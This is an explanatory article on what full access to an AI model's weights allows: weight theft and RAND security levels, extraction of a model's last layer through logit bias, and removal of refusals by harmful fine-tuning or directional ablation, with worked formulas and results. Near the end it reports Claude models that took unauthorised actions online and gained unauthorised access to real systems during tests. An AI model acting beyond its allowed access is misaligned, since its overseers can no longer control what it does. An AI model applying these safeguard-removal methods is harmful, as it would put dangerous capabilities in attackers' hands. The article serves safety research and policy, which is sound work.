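# Full access to an AI model's weights: what attackers and testers can do with a copy, and what follows for open release

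## What a full copy of a model is and what it changes

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called *weights*, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and together with the model's architecture (the fixed plan of its calculations) they determine how the model turns input into output. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has those files has the model. Most users don't have them. They type into a web page or an app, and the model runs on a company's machines. Some developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI, also publish weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called an *open-weight model*, whether or not its code and training data are public.

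*Full access*, called white-box access in the technical literature, means having a model's weights and being free to run, inspect and change them. A person can get it by downloading an open-weight model, by arrangement with a developer, or by theft. It matters for safety because a company's protections against misuse depend partly on controlling users' access to the model, and partly on the weights themselves, which anyone with a copy can change.

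### From text to probabilities

A small program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as a set of connected nodes and each weight as the strength of one connection. A layer combines the incoming numbers according to its weights, draws in information from other tokens, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called *activations*, and the model computes them anew for each input using the same weights.

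The last layer produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software usually draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The model produces refusals in the same way. After a dangerous request, tokens that begin an apology are much more likely than tokens that begin a set of instructions.

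### Pretraining and refusal training

During *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and the training software measures the error, usually as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The software then uses calculus to compute the *gradient*, which shows how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process on the next batch of text. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is good at continuing text and has learned a great deal from it, but does not reliably decline requests.

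That habit comes later. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a chosen, usually small, set of examples. Developers combine it with reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others, to turn the base model into an assistant. Refusal training is the part of this work that deals with harmful requests. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes "legions of workers" who instruct models when and how to refuse. Refusal training adjusts the same weights in the same kind of small steps as the rest of training, and doesn't add a separate set of rules that an attacker would have to get past.

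The order of the two stages affects what an attacker can do later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have great trouble removing it afterwards. Refusal training mostly changes which answers a model gives, leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and is easy to undo. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely.

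A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop harmful use. Refusal training builds a safeguard into the weights, while filters that screen prompts and answers, and staff who watch for abuse, work outside the model. Researchers have tried to build stronger safeguards into the weights. *Data filtering* leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and *unlearning* is training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Safeguards in open-weight models are judged by their *tamper resistance*, which is how much effort it takes to undo them by changing the model.

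### From query access to a full copy

*Query access*, or black-box access, is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Ordinary customers have it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so do most outside organisations that evaluate models. A developer can make query access more useful to testers without handing over the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists such measures as switching off the filters, showing the model's raw reasoning, and providing a version that never had harmlessness training. Testers must still work by sampling the model's outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in a thousand tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once, and this is for a single wording of a single question.

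If the service returns the probability of each token, a tester can add up the logarithms of those probabilities over a whole answer to calculate how likely that answer was. This is faster than sampling repeatedly until it appears. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to make estimates of capability more accurate, but they also note the risk that the probabilities reveal details of the model's size and design.

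A company's fine-tuning service also lets the customer change the model. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private variant on its own servers, and the customer sends queries to it. The company chooses the training method, can screen the examples, and keeps the weights. Screening can miss disguised harmful examples, and the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues lists detecting them as an open problem.

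Developers can give testers even more access without giving up the files. With what the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues calls de facto white-box access, a tester can run any calculation on the model through an interface, including calculations that use gradients and activations, but cannot copy the parameters. In the paper's table of techniques, a full copy adds only one item, copying the parameters, which the table lists as needing "Unrestricted" access.

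Papers name the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as "grey-box" access, and reserve "white-box" for abilities such as changing the error measure that training minimises. The 2024 paper puts all fine-tuning above grey-box access. Readers of a test report therefore learn more from a list of what the testers could do than from the name of the access level.

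A thorough auditor would also want things that full access to the weights does not provide, such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results. Moonshot, for instance, released Kimi K3 for download without the complete training data, as Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* noted. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate term than "open source" for most such releases.

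### What the holder of a copy can do

A copy of a model lets an attacker work offline, much as a stolen password file does. Someone guessing at a login page gets a few tries before the site locks the account, but someone who has stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords can guess as fast as their hardware allows, without the site's operators seeing the attempts.

When someone runs a copy of a model on their own hardware, nobody else counts, slows or reads their queries. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. A private copy has no account to ban and no compulsory filter. A developer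 may publish a filter alongside the weights, but it is a separate program that the user can leave switched off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such tools as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but acknowledges that users can easily disable them.

Someone with a copy can also look inside the model and compute its gradients. Training uses gradients to find changes in the weights that reduce the error, and an attacker can use them to find changes in the prompt that make a forbidden answer more likely. A prompt consists of whole tokens and cannot change by a tiny amount, so the algorithms use gradients to guide a search through possible substitutions. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. They sometimes work on other models too.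 The 2024 paper reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, came from prompts that researchers had optimised on an open model. An attacker with a copy can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the activations while the model runs.

Anyone with a full copy of a model can also change it permanently. *Tampering* covers any change to a model's weights or internal activations after release. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form. Another is *directional ablation*, popularly called "abliteration", which removes the internal direction that drives refusal. People also modify models for legitimate reasons, such as adapting them to minority languages or medical notes, and sometimes to get around safeguards that wrongly block harmless requests. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. CBS News reports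 that the platform used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged the analysis as an attack.

Finally, no one can take a copy back. The 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version for all users. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared. A hosting platform can delete its copy of a model, which deters casual users and slows the spread. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw has reason to keep the old files.

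### What a copy does not supply

Hardware is the most visible limit. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the arithmetic but not storage by much, since the next token may require any of the others. The chipmaker AMD tested the equally large predecessor, Kimi K3, on a system with eight of its data-centre processors. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated that a suitable system for Kimi K3 would cost 100 to 200 million yen, out of reach for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes.

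This barrier protects the largest models, and only for a while. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Among models of any size, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

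The skill and data needed for an attack are harder to estimate than the computing. Fine-tuning normally needs carefully configured code and settings that engineers may take weeks or months to work out, according to the 2024 paper, although automated tools have made it much easier to remove refusals. The 2026 paper estimates that the computing for even thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It leaves open whether finding suitable training examples would delay attackers. An *attack budget* is the computing time, data, money and skill that testers assume an attacker has.

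The remaining limit is what the model has learned. Removing refusals exposes what the weights already contain but adds nothing new. If the model never learned a subject, anyone with a copy has to train it on that subject or supply the missing documents with the question.

### Why testers want the same powers

A tester with query access can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of harmless answers proves that there is none. Internal access offers another kind of evidence. The 2024 paper gives the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. A tester with query access can look for a slant in its conversations, while one who can also see the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's stated politics.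 This is stronger evidence than many balanced replies, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

A tester who owns a copy also has more time, and can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside organisations had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases.

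*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for any audit and points out that its results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is an advantage when testing a closed service, because a failure that appears only after someone has altered the activations may be one that no customer could trigger. Users of an open-weight model can alter it, however, so a test of the unaltered version measures only the mildest case. The UK AI Security Institute accordingly counts full-access audits, along with careful selection of training data, among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models.

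The central method in such an audit is *worst-case fine-tuning*, in which testers train a copy under controlled conditions to be as dangerous as possible, to learn how dangerous an attacker could make it. The *safety gap* is the difference in usable dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards and without them. Worst-case tests were still rare when Casper and colleagues surveyed the field for their 2026 paper, and gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model for which they knew of published pre-release results. Even a thorough test measures one model in isolation, and a decision to publish also depends on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

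## How an attacker or a tester obtains a copy

Besides downloading public weights, stealing them or getting them with the developer's permission, an attacker or a tester can recover some of a model's weights by querying a company's service. Researchers have recovered only a small part of any commercial model this way.

### Public download

An attacker and a tester who download an open-weight model get the same files and pay only for storage and bandwidth. The attacker may not have to modify the model personally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can strip a model's safeguards and pass the altered version on to many others. Altered versions often circulate under names similar to the original's, so a tester should record exactly which files a report covers. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any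 part of a file changes, is enough.

The UK AI Security Institute wants full-access audits to inform the decision to release a model. Since a developer cannot undo publication, testers need to get the weights from the developer beforehand instead of waiting for a public download. The institute also describes intermediate options, such as releasing a model in stages or giving access only to users whose identity the developer has checked.

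### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model's weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, tampering with a supplier's equipment, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker can take a forgotten copy from a poorly protected machine. The study sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a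 security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
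| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

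The limit on outgoing data works because the files are so large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the connection carries one megabyte per second, copying it takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it both ineffective and damaging to legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

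The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. In an example from RAND's press release, an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 per cent chance. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion about a single attempt against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences, so they are not the odds of stealing a leading developer's weights.

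Experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some believed SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

The leading developers appear to be well short of that level. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that two people familiar with security assessments told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3. Anthropic responded that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also put the frontier companies at about SL3.

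Anthropic's published aims are consistent with this rating. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety plans, the company's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect the weights against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The newsletter also says Google DeepMind's plan called for roughly SL4 once AI systems did AI research largely without humans, and criticises the plan for offering only recommendations.

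In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that tightening security further by restricting employees' access and changing supply chains would cost money and could slow development.

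A vulnerable company has not necessarily lost its weights. Ynet noted that the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. Attack Surface AI recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The group could use the model but did not get a copy. RAND, however, counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

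### Reconstruction through a service

An attacker who cannot reach the files can try to work out the weights from the model's answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this for the last layer of several commercial models. In that layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, by a fixed matrix of weights:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

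Here g(p) is the hidden vector for prompt p, W is the matrix, and z is the list of scores that the model turns into probabilities. The length of the hidden vector is the model's *hidden width*, and W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, and the attack depends on this difference.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden width of 2,048. An attacker sends 3,000 random prompts, records all 50,000 scores each time, and sets the responses side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. This matrix has 50,000 rows and 3,000 columns, and

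$$Q = WH$$

where H contains the 3,000 hidden vectors. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For 3,000 unrelated columns the rank would be 3,000. But every column of Q is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of W, so the rank cannot be higher than 2,048. Unless W or the hidden vectors are unusually repetitive, it will be exactly 2,048. Once the attacker has 2,048 independent responses, each of the other 952 is just a combination of them.

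Computers round their results, so the extra columns never cancel out perfectly. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique that gives 3,000 numbers measuring how much Q varies in different directions. The first 2,048 are large and the remaining 952 are close to zero, so the attacker can infer from the sharp drop that the width is 2,048. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and got five widths right to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

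The same decomposition recovers WG, where G is an unknown invertible square matrix. The attacker cannot tell WG from W by looking at outputs, because a model with the matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹g(p) would produce the same scores.

Commercial services returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but OpenAI and Google also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers used it to push four tokens at a time into the returned list alongside a reference token, then subtracted the bias they had added. At four scores per query, recovering the whole matrix in the example above takes 37.5 million queries. Finding only the width takes about 2.25 million, because 3,000 scores from each response are enough.

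These figures are close to what the researchers needed for babbage, an older OpenAI model with a width of 2,048: fewer than 4 million queries and $2 for the width, and fewer than 40 million queries and $12 for the matrix. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that these widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the two matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them.

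One layer is far from a full copy. LLaMA 65B, one of the open models in the test, has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, so its last matrix contains about 262 million of its 65 billion parameters, or 0.4 per cent. Someone who has only this matrix cannot run the model, because the earlier layers turn a prompt into a hidden vector. The rank argument does not apply to the nonlinear steps in those layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. The matrix does reveal the model's width, which hints at its total size, and it might help with other attacks.

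OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence is to forbid customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible, because the researchers could also recover scores using logit bias alone. Removing logit bias entirely would be a stronger defence, but some customers use it for legitimate purposes such as restricting the form of an answer.

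### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a new model to imitate an existing one. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do something similar by collecting answers from a rival's service and using them as training examples. The new model has different weights, and possibly a different architecture, but gives similar answers to the kinds of question in the training examples.

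Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks by their goal. Some attacks, normally including distillation, try to match the target's performance in a particular domain. Others, including their own, try to reproduce the target's output on every possible input. A distilled model may be just as useful to a thief as one that reproduces every output, and they leave open whether stealing some of a model's parameters adds much to the threat that distillation already poses.

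The difference between a distilled model and the original matters more to a tester than to an attacker. A distilled model's activations show how the imitation works, and a rare failure in the original may never have appeared in the answers used to train the distilled model. If a distilled model passes a safety test, the result gives little evidence about the original's weights.

### Access for outside testers

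The remaining way to obtain a copy is with the developer's permission. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have full access, along with information about how the developer built the model, whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny. They believe this improves testing even for models the public will only use through a service. They also warn that weak audits can create unjustified trust, and that early auditing practices tend to become permanent rules.

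The main reason developers give for not sharing weights with outside testers is the risk of leaks. Each tester with the files is one more person who could lose, sell or publish them, and RAND's list of routes to the weights includes access that the organisation itself has approved. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts lower risk as an advantage of query access. Casper and colleagues consider the danger of leaks real but manageable. They suspect that developers also refuse because a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, leading to bad publicity or legal liability.

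One compromise is to have auditors work on site in a secure room, where they can run and modify the model but cannot take the weights away. The paper compares this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Travel and supervision make the arrangement expensive. Contracts can add confidentiality rules and bans on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. The paper also points out that auditors may be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire.

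Another compromise is de facto white-box access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors get complete access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and send the finished tests to the developer to run on the real one. Remote access needs careful design, because keeping the file on the server does not always protect the weights. For example, if an interface returns the products of weights and activations, an auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights, much as Carlini's group reconstructed a layer from its outputs. Sharing a small subset of the weights, however, is unlikely to pose a serious risk. Because the risk varies between requests, one recommendation is to set up a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

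Besides the final weights, testers should ask for the version from before safety training, which lets them measure dangerous abilities without first removing refusals. If that version also fails at a task, the final model probably fails because it lacks the ability. A large difference between the two suggests that safety training is hiding an ability. Testers should also ask for intermediate versions from later in training, which help show when a problem appeared. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors the weights from before and after an attempted fix, along with the examples used for it, so they can judge whether the fix worked.

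Auditors can search a record of the training data for dangerous material, for examples planted to corrupt the model, and for their own test questions, which the model may have memorised. Researchers have found previously overlooked child-abuse content in widely used public datasets this way. The developer's code and internal test results save testers time and show which risks nobody has examined yet. Testers should also secure the right to publish a description of the access they had.

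Most outside evaluators have only query access, but some receive versions of a model that ordinary customers cannot use. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Switching off safeguards does not by itself give testers the weights.

A tester who receives an unprotected model has to contain it as well as keep it secret. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's test, for which the institute had given it internet access. In three other incidents, Claude models running without these safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment.

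Anthropic's leaders have since argued for broader access. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems. UA.News reports that Amodei proposed a law requiring tests by government authorities or licensed outside organisations, along with access for independent evaluators.

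## Removing a model's refusals

Some developers give testers a version of the model from before refusal training. Testers who don't get one have to remove the refusals themselves, as does an attacker with a copy of the weights. Either can fine-tune the model on answers that comply with requests, or use directional ablation, which removes one direction from the model's internal activations and requires no training.

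### Fine-tuning on compliant answers

Fine-tuning can train a model to comply instead of apologising, by the same method that trained it to apologise. The attacker or tester pairs requests with compliant answers and runs training software that adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Suppose the first token of an apology has a score of 5, the first token of a compliant answer has a score of 2, and there are no other options. The apology token then has a probability of 95 per cent. If training lowers its score to 2 and raises the compliant token's score to 5, the compliant token has the 95 per cent probability instead. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts by complying tends to continue that way. A few examples can be enough because the model already has the knowledge to write the rest of the answer.

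In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20, and never had the weights. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safety training, though less severely. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may therefore remove some of the model's refusals by accident.

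In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned a downloaded copy of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. With one graphics processor (GPU) and less than $200, they cut its refusal rate to about 1 per cent on two tests, and the model kept its general abilities.

The technique in their title, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, explains the low price. One matrix in a large model may have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. LoRA leaves this matrix W as it is and trains only a correction to it:

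$$W' = W + BA$$

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, roughly a five-hundredth as many as W. With far fewer numbers to adjust, the software needs much less memory.

### Finding the refusal direction

Fine-tuning needs examples of harmful answers, which someone has to write or find. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only the requests, without answers, and uses no gradients.

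The method relies on how a language model passes information from layer to layer. For each token, the model keeps a running total, a long list of numbers that researchers call the *residual stream*. Each layer calculates something from the total and adds the result to it. The list can be treated as coordinates, so 8,192 numbers mark a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper. Many researchers believe that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that a point lies further along the direction for French when the text is in French.

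To find the direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations. They took them at the fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the model's answer, because by then the model has processed the whole request. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}$$

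The instructions in each group covered many subjects, so differences of topic and wording largely average out, leaving mostly the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Dividing r by its length gives a *unit vector*, which has the same direction but a length of 1. In a model with two dimensions, the harmful instructions might average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8).

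Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate, so a model with 80 layers and five such positions has 400. The researchers tried each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when they removed it and caused them when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

### Deleting it

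To delete the direction, the software has to subtract some multiple of r from each activation x so that nothing along r remains. Call the multiple c. The dot product r·x, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far x extends along the unit vector r. The new activation should have a dot product of zero with r:

$$r \cdot (x - c\,r) = r \cdot x - c\,(r \cdot r) = 0$$

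Since r has length 1, r·r equals 1, and c must equal r·x. The complete operation is

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r$$

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (4, 3), the dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Multiplying r by 4.8 gives (2.88, 3.84), and subtracting that from x leaves (1.12, −0.84). This result has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.12 − 0.8 × 0.84 = 0. The edit removes most of x because x points nearly the same way as r and there are only two dimensions. In a real model, the same edit removes one dimension out of thousands.

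Arditi and colleagues first did this while the model was running, at every layer and every token. They then showed that a single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from particular matrices, so if none of them can contribute anything along r, the total can't contain any either. Each of these matrices, W, becomes

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\mathsf T} W$$

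The altered file is the same size as the original and runs in the same software. Its user needs no special tools and may not know how it was made.

Testers can also use the formula to examine an altered model downloaded from a stranger, by subtracting the original weights from the altered ones. If the model was altered by directional ablation, the difference in each edited matrix is −r rᵀW. Every column is a multiple of r, so the difference has rank one, apart from rounding errors. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves a more complicated difference, so a tester who finds one knows that the model has had further training, which may have changed more than its refusals.

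### Results on 13 models

The researchers tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a test set called JailbreakBench. After ablation, refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers became common. The researchers also added r to the activations of Google's Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga. The model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Deleting the direction might have stopped refusals merely by disrupting the model, but since adding it produces refusals of harmless requests, the direction must have something to do with refusal itself.

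The researchers also edited the weights of six models and ran them on 159 harmful requests from another test, HarmBench. It uses a separate classifier to judge whether an answer does what the request asked. The figures are percentages of answers that the classifier judged successful. The *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's message.

| Model | Unmodified | Edited, usual system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
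|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On the Qwen models, this one edit did about as well as a method that uses gradients to search for a separate prompt for every request. On Llama 2, the result depended heavily on the system prompt. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal, but further analysis suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap. The last column is the relevant one for assessing an open-weight model, because an attacker who runs the model can leave out the system prompt. A tester who kept it would have reported that Llama 2 70B resisted the attack more than 95 per cent of the time.

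Even without the system prompt, more than a third of the larger Llama models' answers failed. The edit disabled most refusals at very little cost, but these figures don't show that a single direction accounts for all of them.

### Is refusal one direction?

Later work suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. According to a review of this research in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can do so. These directions form a cone. In the simplest case, the cone consists of every mixture of two directions in positive amounts, so it contains infinitely many directions.

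*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divided refusals into 11 categories, including safety, lack of ability, and vague requests, and computed a direction for each. The directions differed, though those for safety and content rules were closer to one another than to the rest. Adding any of the directions to activations had much the same effect, with fewer harmful requests wrongly answered but more harmless ones refused. Ablating directions left other components of refusal in place. The researchers explain both results by a core of internal features that all refusals use, plus features specific to each category that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

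The two-dimensional example shows how ablation can remove one kind of refusal but only weaken another. Suppose a second kind depends on the direction s = (0, 1), which overlaps considerably with r = (0.6, 0.8), since their dot product is 0.8. Deleting r from s leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which has length 0.6. The second kind of refusal has lost 40 per cent of its strength, which may or may not be enough to stop the model from refusing. Someone could also delete the remaining direction, but each further deletion risks removing something the model needs.

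Arditi and colleagues computed r by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it could combine the model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. They found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal in the tokens that follow it, and showed by experiment that each works independently. A model can therefore stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) targeted refusal more directly by computing its direction from requests that a model refused and requests that it did not. It otherwise followed the same procedure as Arditi and colleagues, on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

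These findings are mostly a refinement for an attacker, since the simple version is already useful. They matter more to a tester who wants to report that a model has no refusals left, because testing one category of request doesn't show whether the model still refuses others.

### GLM-5.3

In 2026 Anthropic applied directional ablation to GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models then available. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched the model in August after delaying its release for safety tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's findings on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class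 hacking abilities*, points out that closed developers are losing customers to cheaper open models, but calls any link between this and the report speculation.

The ablation took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Tom's Hardware gives the same figures for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. If that is right, ablating the full model presumably cost more. Even ten times $4,400 would be less than a thousandth of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

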